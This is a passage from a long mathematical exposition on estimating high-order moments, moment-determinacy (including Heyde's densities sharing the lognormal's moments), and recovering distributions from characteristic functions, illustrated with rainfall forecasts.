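High-order moments are hard to estimate because they depend heavily on rare outcomes. Only 0.27% of normal outcomes lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, but they account for 77% of the 12th moment. Outcomes beyond 4 standard deviations, about one in 16,000, account for a quarter of it. A year of data will almost certainly contain no outcomes that extreme, so the sample moment will usually be too low.

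Part of the cost comes from using raw powers. Feldheim and Sodin extend the polynomial argument to moments that match only approximately. They compare any distribution with the arcsine distribution, whose density is 1/(π√(1 − x²)) on (−1, 1), and show that the cumulative distribution functions differ by at most a constant times

1/n + |a₁| + |a₂|/2 + … + |aₙ|/n.

Here aₖ is the average of the Chebyshev polynomial Tₖ, defined by Tₖ(cos θ) = cos kθ. The first term shrinks as the editor uses more orders, and the others measure the mismatch. For outcomes in [−1, 1], Tₖ stays between −1 and 1, so its average over N observations has a standard error of at most 1/√N at every order. This bound does not apply to rainfall, which has no fixed upper limit.

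### Heavy tails and moments that don't exist

The exponential column of the table shows the effect of a heavier tail. The kth moment of an exponential distribution with mean 1 is k!, while the standard deviation of Yᵏ is close to √((2k)!), which grows much faster. *Derivative moments in stationary homogeneous shear turbulence* reports this pattern for velocity gradients in simulated turbulent flow, whose distribution is roughly exponential. *Explorations into the inertial and integral scales of homogeneous axisymmetric turbulence* (2012) estimates that the 12th moment of velocity differences depends on events with a probability of about 10⁻⁹, and that measuring it precisely may take a very long time.

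With still heavier tails, the standard error is infinite. *On the limiting distribution of sample central moments* gives a finite moment of order 2k as the condition for the kth sample central moment, which uses deviations from the mean, to have an approximately normal error in large samples. Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a fourth moment of 25 but an infinite eighth moment. The error of its sample fourth moment shrinks only like N^(−1/5), so ten times the accuracy takes 100,000 times as many observations, instead of the usual 100.

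A sample moment always exists, even when the true moment does not, because it is the average of finitely many finite numbers. The Cauchy distribution has an infinite second moment, but the second moment of any Cauchy sample is finite. It is typically around 1.4N for N observations, or about 140 for a sample of 100 and 14,000 for a sample of 10,000. An editor with a single sample would see an ordinary-looking number and could compare it with a forecast's variance.

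One way to check a sample moment is to recompute it as observations accumulate and see whether it settles. Another is to plot yᵏ times the estimated density, as the paper on shear turbulence does. If the curve is still high at the largest observations, the sample does not cover the part of the distribution that determines the moment. *Critical moment definition and estimation* (2011) defines a critical order for each sample size, up to which the sample moment correctly represents the true one, and treats finding that order as an estimation problem.

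## When even all the moments fail to identify a distribution

Two different distributions can have the same moments of every order. A distribution is moment-determinate, or determinate for short, if no other distribution has all the same moments, and indeterminate if another does.

The editor can check whether a forecast P is determinate, meaning that no other distribution has the same moments, without knowing the true distribution Q. If P is determinate and Q has the same moments, then Q equals P. Otherwise, even knowing every moment of Q exactly would not show that the forecast is right.

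### Three moment problems

Whether the moments identify a distribution depends on which outcomes are possible. Mathematicians name three versions of the question after the people who first solved them.

| Moment problem | Possible outcomes | Do the moments identify the distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff (1920) | a bounded interval | always |
| Stieltjes (1894) | zero and above | sometimes |
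| Hamburger (1920) | the whole real line | sometimes |

In *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem*, Schmüdgen (2020) uses Weierstrass's approximation theorem to show that moments identify a distribution on a bounded interval. The theorem says that for every continuous function h on the interval and every positive ε, some polynomial stays within ε of h. If P and Q have the same moments, that polynomial has the same average under both, so the averages of h under P and Q differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the two averages of h are equal. Taking h to be a step function with its jump replaced by an increasingly steep ramp then shows that P and Q have the same cumulative distribution function.

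For outcomes between −1 and 1, a loss that uses every moment is therefore strictly proper. An example is the sum of (mₖ − yᵏ)²/2ᵏ over all k, where mₖ is the forecast's kth moment. The proof fails on an unbounded range, because every nonconstant polynomial grows without limit and so can't stay close to a bounded function.

Some distributions are uniquely determined by their moments among distributions on the nonnegative real numbers, but not among distributions on the whole real line. Lin notes that this happens only for certain discrete distributions that put positive probability on zero.

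### Distributions with the same moments as the lognormal

A variable X is lognormal if log X is normal. When log X has mean 0 and variance 1, the density of X is

g(x) = exp(−(log x)²/2) / (x√(2π)) for x > 0,

and its kth moment is exp(k²/2). Stieltjes found in 1894 that other distributions have these moments too, and Chris Heyde put the example into the language of probability in 1963. For any a between −1 and 1, Heyde's density is

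gₐ(x) = g(x) [1 + a sin(2π log x)].

The bracket lies between 0 and 2, so gₐ is never negative. To see that the sine term changes no moment, substitute t = log x in its contribution to the kth moment:

∫ xᵏ g(x) sin(2π log x) dx = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(kt − t²/2) sin(2πt) dt.

Completing the square gives kt − t²/2 = k²/2 − (t − k)²/2. With s = t − k, the integral becomes

exp(k²/2) × (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−s²/2) sin(2π(s + k)) ds.

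Because k is a whole number, sin(2π(s + k)) equals sin(2πs). The integrand is then an even function times an odd one, so the integral is zero. The case k = 0 shows that gₐ integrates to 1.

The densities are quite different. With a = 1, Heyde's density is zero at 0.78, 2.12 and 5.75, and twice the lognormal density at 1.28 and 3.49. The probability of an outcome between 1.65 and 2.72 is 15.0% under the lognormal and 5.4% under Heyde's distribution.

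Some discrete distributions have the same moments as well. Slides by Stoyanov give a family in which Y takes the values c·eⁿ for every whole number n, positive or negative, with probability

c⁻ⁿ exp(−n²/2) / A,

where c is any positive number and A makes the probabilities sum to 1. With c = 1, the probability is 0.399 at 1, 0.242 at each of 0.37 and 2.72, and 0.054 at each of 0.14 and 7.39. The kth moment is

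Σ exp(nk − n²/2)/A = exp(k²/2) Σ exp(−(n − k)²/2)/A = exp(k²/2),

because replacing n by n − k only renumbers the terms of the sum.

*Size bias for one and all* (2013) attributes these distributions to Chihara in 1970 and Leipnik in 1979, and shows that the lognormal is a mixture of them. This explains Heyde's example. Draw X from the lognormal and write log X as a whole number n plus a fraction u between 0 and 1. Given u, X must be one of the values e^(u+n), and its probabilities are those of Y with c = eᵘ. Heyde's sine term makes some fractions more common and others rarer, but every such Y has the same moments, so the moments of X do not change. Leipnik called the lognormal's case "strong nonuniqueness" in *The lognormal distribution and strong nonuniqueness of the moment problem* (1981).

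According to Lin, if a distribution is not determined by its moments, infinitely many distributions with densities share those moments, and so do infinitely many discrete ones.

### Scoring the lognormal against Heyde's density

Suppose outcomes follow Heyde's density with a = 1 and a forecaster states the lognormal. The log-loss gap is the average of log(1 + sin(2π log x)) under the true density. The fraction u is almost uniform under the lognormal, so with θ = 2πu the gap is the average over a full circle of

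(1 + sin θ) log(1 + sin θ).

The average of log(1 + sin θ) is −log 2 and the average of sin θ log(1 + sin θ) is 1, so the gap is their sum, 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307. Berg and Pedersen (2026), in *On the entropy of the log-normal distribution*, compute entropies of 1.4189 for the lognormal and 1.1121 for Heyde's density, which differ by the same amount.

The last column again gives the number of independent outcomes needed to separate the forecasts by two standard errors.

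| Loss | Heyde's density (truth) | Lognormal | Gap | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.112 | 1.419 | 0.307 | 12 |
| Integrated squared loss | −0.543 | −0.362 | 0.181 | 28 |
| CRPS | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.0047 | 30 |
| Mean-variance loss | 2.541 | 2.541 | 0 | never |

A loss that uses only moments, however many, also gives the two forecasts the same score for every outcome. The CRPS gap is under 1% of the expected CRPS because the peaks and troughs of the sine term largely cancel in the cumulative distribution functions. These functions never differ by more than 0.065. If the outcomes instead follow the discrete distribution with c = 1, the CRPS gap of the lognormal forecast is 0.031.

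Low moments are not much better at distinguishing these two distributions when outcomes have an upper limit. If every outcome above 1,000 is recorded as 1,000, both distributions lie on a bounded interval, so each is determined by its full set of moments. But less than 0.005% of the lognormal's third moment comes from outcomes above 1,000, so the first three moments of the two capped distributions still agree to within 0.005%.

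Taking logarithms of the outcomes has a similar effect. Under the lognormal forecast, log X is normal, and a normal distribution is determined by its moments, so some moment of log X must differ between the two distributions. But the differences in the first three moments are tiny or zero. The mean of log X is 0 under the lognormal and 0.000000017 under Heyde's density, the second moments are equal, and the third moments differ by 0.0000006.

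Some statisticians choose the density with the highest entropy among those with a given list of moments. In 2024 Novi Inverardi and Tagliani claimed that the lognormal has the highest entropy of all densities with its moments. Berg and Pedersen disproved this by showing that Heyde's density with a ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ has a higher entropy, although only by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

### Conditions that guarantee determinacy

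The simplest condition, also called Cramér's condition, is a finite moment generating function, meaning that E[exp(c|X|)] is finite for some positive c. It holds if the tails shrink at least as fast as an exponential distribution's.

A weaker condition, published by Torsten Carleman in 1926, uses only the moments. A distribution on the whole line is determinate if the sum of

m₂ₖ^(−1/(2k))

over k = 1, 2, 3, … is infinite. Klebanov and Mkrtchyan's bound proves this result, because it tends to zero when the sum is infinite.

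Cramér's condition implies Carleman's. Let B be the finite value of E[exp(c|X|)]. The power series of exp(c|x|) contains the term (cx)²ᵏ/(2k)!, and all its terms are positive, so

m₂ₖ ≤ B (2k)!/c²ᵏ ≤ B (2k/c)²ᵏ.

Each term of Carleman's sum is therefore at least a constant times 1/k, and the sum of 1/k is infinite.

For outcomes that cannot be negative, weaker conditions are enough for the moments to identify the distribution. Hardy's condition requires only that E[exp(c√X)] be finite for some positive c. Let S be √X with a random sign, positive or negative with equal probability. The odd moments of S are zero, and its 2kth moment is the kth moment of X, so the moments of X determine those of S. Since S satisfies Cramér's condition, its moments identify its distribution, and therefore that of X = S². Applying Carleman's condition to S gives the corresponding condition for X, that the sum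 of mₖ^(−1/(2k)) is infinite. G. H. Hardy proved that his condition suffices in 1917–18, and Lin remarks that the result went unnoticed for about a century.

A distribution that fails one of these conditions may still be determinate. For example, densities whose tails behave like exp(−√x/log x) fail Hardy's condition but satisfy Carleman's (Patie and Vaidyanathan, 2018, *Non-classical Tauberian and Abelian type criteria for the moment problem*).

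Lin and Stoyanov (2025), in *New Sufficient Conditions for Moment-determinacy via the Probability Density Tails*, extend a condition due to Wei and Zhang that uses only the density far from the centre. In one version, we move outwards from x by a constant multiple of log |x| and divide the new density by the old one. If this ratio stays below some number less than 1 for all large |x|, the distribution is determinate. A shorter move is also enough if it keeps the ratio below such a number. Ada's exponential distribution with mean 5 meets the condition, because moving out by 5 millimetres always divides the density by e. For the lognormal the ratio tends to 1, so the condition does not apply.

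### Krein's condition for indeterminacy

To show that a distribution is indeterminate, we can use a condition due to Mark Krein. If a distribution on the whole line has a positive density f, all its moments are finite, and

∫ −log f(x)/(1 + x²) dx

is finite, then the distribution is indeterminate. For outcomes that cannot be negative, f(x²) replaces f(x) and the integral runs over positive x. Henrik Pedersen later showed that checking the integral over the tails is enough.

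Lin's survey outlines why the condition works. If the integral is finite, there is a complex-valued function w with |w(x)| = f(x) and

∫ w(x) exp(itx) dx = 0 for every t ≥ 0.

Differentiating k times and setting t = 0 gives ∫ xᵏ w(x) dx = 0 for every k. The real part of w is never larger than f in absolute value, so adding it to f gives another density with the same moments. If the real part is zero everywhere, the imaginary part works instead.

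The table applies the conditions to several distributions.

| Distribution | Tail of the density, roughly | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | exp(−x²/2) | Cramér | determinate |
| Exponential with mean 5 | exp(−x/5) | Cramér, for c < 0.2 | determinate |
| Square of an exponential variable with mean 1 | exp(−√x) | Hardy, for c < 1 | determinate |
| Cube of an exponential variable with mean 1 | exp(−x^(1/3)) | Krein | indeterminate |
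| Cube of a standard normal variable | exp(−\|x\|^(2/3)/2) | Krein | indeterminate |
| Lognormal | exp(−(log x)²/2)/x | Krein | indeterminate |

Ada's and Ben's forecasts are both determinate, meaning their full lists of moments identify them. For the cube of a normal variable, Krein's integral behaves like the integral of |x|^(2/3)/(1 + x²), which is finite because the integrand shrinks like |x|^(−4/3). The integral is also finite for the lognormal, because the numerator grows only like the square of log x. The lognormal's Carleman sum, the sum of exp(−k/4), is about 3.5, but a finite Carleman sum alone doesn't prove indeterminacy.

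Schmüdgen shows that a density proportional to exp(−|x|^β) on the whole real line is determined by its moments when β is at least 1, but not when β is smaller. For densities of this form on [0, ∞), the threshold is β = ½.

Christian Berg constructed explicit rivals for the cube of a normal variable in 1988. Let Z be standard normal, and let W have density

[1 + cos(½√3 z² + π/3)] exp(−z²/2)/√(2π).

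Z³ and W³ have the same moments of every order, although Z has variance 1 and W has variance 0.69. According to Lin, the moments of |Z|³ determine its distribution, even though those of Z³ do not. The odd moments of Z³ are all zero, while those of |Z|³ are positive and provide extra information.

A realistic rainfall forecast often mixes a probability of no rain with a density for the amount on wet days, so Krein's condition does not apply directly. *On a moment determinacy conjecture of Bertoin and Yor* (2026) handles such cases by applying a Krein-type condition to only part of a distribution. If that part is indeterminate, so is the whole distribution, because replacing the part with another that has the same total probability and moments leaves the overall moments unchanged. For example, a forecast that gives a 40% chance of a dry day and a lognormal amount otherwise is indeterminate,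 because Heyde's density can replace the lognormal part.

### When converging moments imply converging distributions

Forecasters often approximate a distribution by a sequence of simpler ones, and moments are a convenient way to check that the sequence converges. By the Fréchet-Shohat theorem of 1931, if the kth moments of the sequence converge to a finite number mₖ for each k, then m₁, m₂, … are the moments of some distribution F. If F is determinate, the sequence converges weakly to F, meaning that the cumulative distribution functions converge to that of F at every point where F is continuous.

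For example, suppose we toss a fair coin n times, count +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and divide the total by √n. The odd moments are zero. The second moment is 1, the fourth is 3 − 2/n, and as n grows every even moment converges to the corresponding moment of the standard normal distribution. Since the normal distribution is determinate, the cumulative distribution functions converge to the normal one, which is the central limit theorem for coin tosses.

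If F is indeterminate, the conclusion can fail. Consider a sequence that alternates between the lognormal and Heyde's density with a = 1. Every moment is constant along the sequence, so all the moments converge. But the probability of an outcome between 1.65 and 2.72 switches between 15.0% and 5.4%.

Indeterminacy also limits how tight the Lindsay-Basak bound can be. The bound at a value is at least the probability that any distribution with the given moments places there. The discrete distribution with c = 1 has all the lognormal's moments and places probability 0.399 on the value 1, so the bound at 1 never falls below 0.399, however many moments match.

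### Infinitely many moments on a bounded interval

All the moments together identify a distribution on a bounded interval, but an infinite selection of them may not. For outcomes between a and b, with 0 < a < b, the Müntz-Szász theorem implies that the moments of selected orders n₁, n₂, … identify the distribution if the sum of 1/nⱼ is infinite. The even orders are therefore enough, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + … is infinite.

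The moments of orders 1, 4, 9, 16, … are not enough to identify a distribution, because the sum of the reciprocals of these orders is finite (π²/6). In *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences*, Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth (2021) point to a standard argument that yields different distributions with bounded densities that agree on all these moments.

The requirement that a be positive also matters. The uniform distributions on [−1, 1] and [0, 1] have the same even moments, because the moment of order 2k is 1/(2k + 1) for both.

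Bürgin and colleagues also built pairs of different densities that are infinitely differentiable and still share infinitely many moments. They divide part of the interval into pieces that get shorter towards its right end, and place one small oscillating function on each piece. Each new function has zero moments up to the last order already matched, so adding it keeps the earlier matched moments equal.

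High moments depend mainly on the largest outcomes, so at some higher order a small multiple of the new function cancels the combined contribution of the earlier functions. The sum of these functions has infinitely many zero moments. Adding a small multiple of this sum to a smooth density gives one distribution of the pair, and subtracting the same multiple gives the other.

Their construction does not let them choose which moments agree. They conjecture that for any set of orders nⱼ with a finite sum of 1/nⱼ, there are distinct distributions with continuous densities whose moments of those orders agree. They also prove that the effect cannot occur with polynomial densities, or more generally with densities given piecewise by convergent power series.

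Bürgin and colleagues refuted several published claims that any two distributions with continuous densities on a bounded interval can be ranked by which has the larger moments from some order onwards. They constructed pairs in which the larger moment keeps switching from one distribution to the other as the order increases.

### Weighting the moments with a kernel

Labouriau (2026), in *Distributional Statistical Models*, proposes multiplying each power of X by a fixed positive function K that shrinks rapidly in the tails. The kth weighted moment, which Labouriau calls a weak moment, is

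E[Xᵏ K(X)].

With the Gaussian kernel K(x) = exp(−x²/2), every weighted moment exists for every distribution, including the Cauchy, because xᵏK(x) is bounded. Labouriau uses these moments to estimate the centre of a Cauchy distribution, for which the ordinary sample mean is useless.

Labouriau proves that the weighted moments for a fixed Gaussian kernel K identify every distribution. For a probability distribution P, the result follows from Cramér's condition. Multiplying P by K gives a finite measure whose tails shrink so fast that its moment generating function is finite, so its moments determine it. Since K is positive everywhere, dividing this measure by K recovers P.

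The weighted moments therefore distinguish the lognormal from Heyde's densities, but the difference is small. With K(x) = exp(−x²/2), the first weighted moment is 0.353 for the lognormal and 0.357 for Heyde's density with a = 1. An editor would need about 8,700 outcomes to separate the two distributions by two standard errors using only this moment, but 12 using the log loss.

Some kernels do not identify every distribution. A point mass at a value where K is zero contributes nothing to any weighted moment, so if K is zero at two values, the weighted moments cannot detect probability moved from one to the other. A kernel can also shrink too slowly. Labouriau's example is

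K(x) = exp(−(1 + x²)^(1/4)),

which is positive everywhere and shrinks faster than any power of x. But its tails are like exp(−√|x|), and Krein's condition shows that the moments of K itself do not determine it. Labouriau's guarantee for densities requires K(x) ≤ C exp(−a|x|) for some positive constants C and a, which every Gaussian kernel satisfies.

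## Moving from moments to characteristic functions, and where convergence fails

The usual way to recover a forecast's density from all its moments is to sum a series to get the characteristic function φ(t), then integrate φ(t) to get the density. Gressmann and colleagues object that this requires stricter convergence assumptions than using the density directly. They are right about the series, which fails for many ordinary distributions, but the characteristic function itself needs no such assumptions.

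### Adding up the moment series

The exponential function has the power series exp(itx) = 1 + itx + (itx)²/2! + … . Replacing x with the random variable X and averaging each term gives

φ(t) = 1 + it m₁ + (it)² m₂/2! + (it)³ m₃/3! + … .

Averaging term by term is valid when E[exp(|tX|)] is finite, because the expected absolute values of the terms then have a finite sum. Cramér's condition requires this expectation to be finite for some nonzero t. Lin notes that the condition is equivalent to convergence of the even-order terms on some interval around t = 0. A power series that converges on an interval around zero converges absolutely inside it, so the full series also has a positive radius of convergence exactly when Cramér's condition holds.

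For the standard normal distribution the odd moments are zero and the series becomes

1 − t²/2 + (t²/2)²/2! − (t²/2)³/3! + … = exp(−t²/2),

which converges for every t. The series also converges for every t if the outcomes are bounded, because the kth moment then grows no faster than the kth power of the bound.

Even when the series converges, it can be impractical. For the standard normal at t = 5, the sum is 0.0000037, but the term from the 24th moment is about 30,000. A 1% error in that moment would shift the answer by about 300.

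The exponential distribution with mean 1 has kth moment k!, so the factorials cancel and the series is 1 + it + (it)² + …, which converges only for |t| < 1. At t = 2 the first partial sums are 1, 1 + 2i, −3 + 2i and −3 − 6i, each further than the last from the true value, 1/(1 − 2i) = 0.2 + 0.4i.

Ada's distribution has mean 5, so her series converges only for |t| < 0.2. At t = 0.2 the partial sums cycle through 1, 1 + i, i and 0. The average of these four values is the correct value, 0.5 + 0.5i.

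### Reaching larger t by restarting the series

Analytic continuation extends the result beyond the range where the series converges. The series gives φ and all its derivatives at a point s inside that range. A new power series centred at s then gives φ at points further out.

The jth derivative of φ at s is E[(iX)ʲ exp(isX)], which is at most E|X|ʲ in absolute value. The new series therefore converges at least as far from s as Cramér's condition guarantees for the series at zero, and enough restarts reach any t. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, a series centred at s converges up to a distance of √(1 + s²). One restart at s = 0.9 extends the range from 1 to about 2.2, and 23 terms of the new series give φ(2) to within 1%.

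According to Lin, Patrick Billingsley used analytic continuation to prove that the moments identify a distribution whenever the series converges near zero. They can also identify it when the series does not. For example, the square of an exponential variable with mean 1 satisfies Hardy's condition, so its moments identify its distribution, but its kth moment is (2k)!, which grows too fast for the series to converge.

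The table gives the absolute sizes of the terms at t = 0.1.

| Term | Exponential, mean 1 | Its square | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.165 |
| 2nd | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.037 |
| 3rd | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 4th | 0.0001 | 0.17 | 0.012 |
| 6th | 0.000001 | 0.67 | 0.091 |
| 8th | 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 | 20 |
| 10th | 10⁻¹⁰ | 67 | 143,000 |

For the squared variable, the editor can first find the distribution of its square root with a random sign, whose moment series converges for |t| < 1, and then square that variable. No similar method works for the lognormal, because other distributions have the same moments.

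The first few terms of a divergent series can still be useful when t is small. The error from stopping early is at most E|tX|ⁿ/n!, where n is the order of the first omitted term. Because a lognormal variable is never negative, this bound equals the absolute value of the first omitted term. At t = 0.1, stopping after the third-order term shows that φ(0.1) is within 0.0125 of 0.963 + 0.150i. The same estimate applies to every distribution with the lognormal's moments, including Heyde's densities. At t = 1, the absolute values of the terms are 1, 1.65, 3.7 and 15. They grow from the start, so the series gives no useful approximation.

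### The Cauchy distribution and the corner at zero

The Cauchy distribution has no moments to use in the series. Its characteristic function, exp(−|t|), has a corner at t = 0, so it has no derivative there from which to calculate a mean.

Lototsky (2025), in *A note on characteristic functions*, relates a distribution's moments to the derivatives of its characteristic function φ at zero. If the first n moments exist, φ has n derivatives at zero, and its Taylor series up to order n approximates φ(t) near zero with an error that shrinks faster than |t|ⁿ. Conversely, an nth derivative at zero guarantees n moments if n is even, but only n − 1 if n is odd. For example, a symmetric distribution whose density falls like 1/(x² log x) has no mean, yet its characteristic function has a first derivative at zero.

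### From the characteristic function back to the distribution

The uniqueness theorem for characteristic functions states that two distributions with the same φ(t) for all real t are identical. To prove it, add a little normal noise to X. Let Z be standard normal and independent of X, and let ε be a small positive number. The density of X + εZ at x is

(1/2π) ∫ exp(−itx) φ(t) exp(−ε²t²/2) dt.

This integral always converges, because |φ(t)| is at most 1 and the last factor shrinks very fast. The formula depends on X only through φ, so two variables with the same φ give the same density for every ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the distribution of X + εZ converges weakly to that of X, so the two variables have the same distribution.

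There is also a direct formula. If x and y are points where the cumulative distribution function F is continuous, then

F(x) − F(y) = lim (1/2π) ∫ [exp(−itx) − exp(−ity)]/(−it) × φ(t) dt,

where the integral runs from −T to T and the limit is for T growing without bound. This formula works for every distribution, whether or not it has a density.

The formula for a density needs more. If the integral of |φ(t)| over the whole line is finite, the distribution has the density

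f(x) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−itx) φ(t) dt.

For the Cauchy distribution, the integral of exp(−|t|) is 2, and the inversion formula gives the correct density, 1/(π(1 + x²)). The lognormal's characteristic function φ is also integrable, because the density is smooth and φ therefore shrinks faster than any power of 1/t.

A density obtained this way is always bounded and continuous, so the condition fails for any density with a jump. The uniform distribution on [−1, 1] has φ(t) = sin t / t, and the integral of |sin t / t| from −T to T grows like log T. Ada's exponential density jumps at zero, and its |φ(t)| shrinks only like 1/(5t), also too slowly for its integral to converge.

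The density formula often still works as a limit. Integrating from −T to T for the uniform distribution gives

[Si(T(1 + x)) + Si(T(1 − x))]/(2π),

where Si(u) is the integral of sin v / v from 0 to u. As T grows, this approaches ½ inside the interval and 0 outside it. At the edges it approaches ¼, the midpoint of the jump. Just inside each edge there is always a peak of about 0.545, which gets narrower as T grows but not lower. Engineers know this overshoot as the Gibbs phenomenon.

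### Distributions without a density

A rainfall forecast with a 40% chance of a dry day and an exponential amount with mean 5 otherwise has

φ(t) = 0.4 + 0.6/(1 − 5it).

φ(t) approaches 0.4 as t grows, so the density integral cannot converge, and the distribution has no density. The editor can recover the chance of a dry day by averaging φ(t) over −T to T and letting T grow. For any other value a, averaging exp(−ita)φ(t) in the same way gives the probability of exactly a.

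If X takes only whole-number values, φ repeats every 2π. Lototsky also notes that a characteristic function with period 2π belongs to a whole-number variable and that its Fourier coefficients are the probabilities, so one period is enough to find them all. For a gauge that reads in tenths of a millimetre, the editor needs φ(t) only for |t| up to 10π, or about 31.

Even when a distribution puts no probability on single values, φ can fail to shrink to zero as t grows. Lototsky's counterexample is the random sum of ±1/k! over k = 1, 2, 3, …, with a coin toss for each sign. No single value has positive probability, but φ keeps returning close to 1. At t = 2π × 10!, about 23 million, it is 0.84.

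### What stopping at a finite frequency costs

A computer has to stop the integral at some T. Bobkov, in *On the Remainder Term in the Approximate Fourier Inversion Formula*, bounds the resulting error in F(x) − F(y), for all x and y at once, by

(2/π) ∫ |φ(t)|/t dt, integrated from T upwards.

This depends on how quickly φ shrinks, and therefore on how smooth the distribution is. When the integral is infinite, Bobkov gives a separate bound of 2/T + 4 log T / T for any density that never exceeds 1. The next table shows how far the integral must extend to guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

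| What the editor knows | T |
|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.2 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 64 |
| Only that the density never exceeds 1 | 3,460 |

The distributions in the first two rows also satisfy the condition in the third, so their characteristic functions let the integral stop much earlier. But Bobkov proves that the logarithm in the general bound is necessary. The worst cases put their probability on many short, evenly spaced strips about 2π/T apart, so the pattern repeats at about frequency T, where the integral stops.

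### When converging characteristic functions imply converging distributions

By Paul Lévy's continuity theorem, if the characteristic functions φₙ(t) of a sequence of distributions converge to some φ(t) for every t, and φ is continuous at t = 0, then φ is the characteristic function of a distribution and the sequence converges weakly to that distribution. Conversely, weak convergence implies that the characteristic functions converge for every t. Unlike the Fréchet-Shohat theorem for moments, Lévy's theorem doesn't require the moments to exist or to determine the limit.

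Pointwise convergence of characteristic functions implies convergence in distribution only if the limit is continuous at zero. The normal distribution with mean 0 and variance n has φₙ(t) = exp(−nt²/2), which converges to 0 for every t except t = 0, where it is always 1. This limit is discontinuous at zero, so it can't be a characteristic function. The cumulative distribution function converges to ½ at every x, because the probability spreads out to infinity in both directions.

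Distributions can converge weakly even when their densities do not converge. Suppose a forecaster states the uniform distribution on [0, 1] and the true density is 1 + cos(2πnx). The cumulative distribution functions never differ by more than 1/(2πn), so they converge as n grows, and the characteristic functions converge at each fixed t. But at t = 2πn the true characteristic function is ½ and the forecast's is 0, so the disagreement moves to higher frequencies without getting smaller.

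The CRPS gap is 1/(8π²n²), which is about 0.00013 at n = 10 and keeps shrinking as n grows, while the log-loss gap is 0.307 and the integrated squared gap is ½ for every n.

### Two distributions that agree on an interval

Checking φ over a limited range of t can miss a difference entirely. Let

φ₁(t) = max(0, 1 − |t|),

and let φ₂ equal φ₁ on [−1, 1] and repeat with period 2 outside it. A criterion of George Pólya, which Lototsky states, shows that φ₁ is a characteristic function. It is enough that φ₁ is even, starts at 1, is convex for t > 0 and approaches 0. The corresponding density is (1 − cos x)/(πx²).

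The periodic φ₂ is the characteristic function of a discrete distribution on multiples of π. Its Fourier coefficients give probability ½ at 0 and 2/(π²k²) at πk for every odd k, positive or negative, which is 0.203 at each of ±π and 0.023 at each of ±3π. These probabilities sum to 1. The other distribution has a smooth density, but the two characteristic functions are identical on [−1, 1]. The cumulative distribution functions differ by 0.25 at zero.

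Kim (2013) constructs another pair the same way, from a cubic curve and its repetition with period 2π. The two agree on [−π, π], and the repeated curve is the characteristic function of a random variable that takes only nonzero integer values.

This can't happen with Ada's or Ben's forecasts. If another distribution has the same φ as Ben's normal forecast on an interval around zero, all their derivatives at zero agree, and so do all their moments. No other distribution has the same moments as a normal distribution, so the two are the same. The interval has to include zero, because a different distribution can match a normal characteristic function on any interval that excludes zero.

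For outcomes that cannot be negative, such as rainfall, two distributions are identical if their characteristic functions agree on any interval. When X is nonnegative, E[exp(izX)] also exists for complex z with a positive imaginary part, because the extra factor exp(−Im(z)X) never exceeds 1. This expectation is an analytic function of z on the upper half of the complex plane, and two such functions that agree on an interval of the real line agree everywhere.

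The characteristic functions of the lognormal and Heyde's density therefore cannot coincide on any interval. Their difference shrinks faster than any power of t as t → 0, because all their derivatives agree at zero.

### Esseen's smoothing inequality

Carl-Gustav Esseen's inequality turns approximate agreement over a limited range into a bound on the difference between cumulative distribution functions. Vershynin (2026), in *Two Friendly Proofs of the Berry-Esseen Theorem*, states it in this form. If G has a density that never exceeds M, then for every T > 0 the largest difference between F and G is at most

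2 ∫ |φ_F(t) − φ_G(t)|/|t| dt + C M/T,

where the integral runs from −T to T and C is a fixed constant.

The proof averages the difference D(x) = F(x) − G(x) over a narrow window of width about 1/T. Suppose the largest value of D is d. Since F never decreases and G rises by at most M per unit, D cannot drop quickly, and it stays above d/2 over a stretch of length about d/(3M). Averaging therefore cannot remove the difference unless d is of order M/T, and this case produces the second term of the bound. Vershynin chooses a window whose Fourier transform is zero outside [−T, T], so the averaged difference depends only on frequencies in that range.

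The two distributions whose characteristic functions agree on [−1, 1] show why the density bound matters. Dividing both variables by T extends the agreement to [−T, T], but the largest difference between the cumulative distribution functions is still 0.25. The maximum density M rises from 1/(2π) to T/(2π), so M/T stays at 1/(2π). For the bound to hold, C/(2π) must be at least 0.25, so C must be at least π/2.

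The limited range makes the inequality useful for sums of coin tosses. With 100 tosses, the total divided by 10 has the characteristic function cos(t/10)¹⁰⁰. This is close to the normal characteristic function, exp(−t²/2), for moderate t, but at t = 10π it returns to 1, while the normal value is about 10⁻²¹⁴. Vershynin therefore stops at a T proportional to √n for n tosses, before the first return. The result is the Berry-Esseen theorem, which bounds the error of the normal approximation by a constant times 1/√n. For 100 tosses, the two cumulative distribution functions differ by 0.040 at zero.

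### Estimating the characteristic function from outcomes

The empirical characteristic function of n outcomes is the average

φ̂(t) = (1/n) × [exp(ity₁) + … + exp(ityₙ)].

Each term in the average φ̂(t) has absolute value 1, so the average has a standard error of at most 1/√n at any fixed t, even for Cauchy outcomes. For a year of readings, that bound is 0.052. The editor gains nothing by computing sample moments first, because a sample has finitely many values and its moment series therefore always converges to φ̂(t).

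Keeping the error small at every t at once is hard. Where the true φ(t) is near zero, φ̂(t) is the average of n points scattered around the unit circle, and the chance that its absolute value exceeds a is roughly exp(−na²). So over a range containing about T nearly independent frequencies, the largest error is roughly √(log T / n), which is about 0.14 for 365 readings and T = 1,000.

Sándor Csörgő and Vilmos Totik proved in 1983 that the largest error of the empirical characteristic function over |t| ≤ Tₙ tends to zero if log Tₙ / n does, and that in general no weaker condition is enough. Lebedeva and Ushakov (2007) cite this result in *Uniformly Consistent Estimators of the Characteristic Function*.

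If a distribution has a density, the estimate φ̂(t) cannot be accurate at every t on the line. With ten readings, a pigeonhole argument shows that among the first 60 million values in the sequence t = 100, 200, 300 and so on, there is at least one where all ten angles tyⱼ are within 60 degrees of a whole number of turns. The real part of φ̂(t) is then at least ½, while the true φ(t) is close to zero. For discrete distributions the estimate is accurate over the whole line, a result Lebedeva and Ushakov credit to Feuerverger and Mureika's *The Empirical Characteristic Function and Its Applications* (1977).

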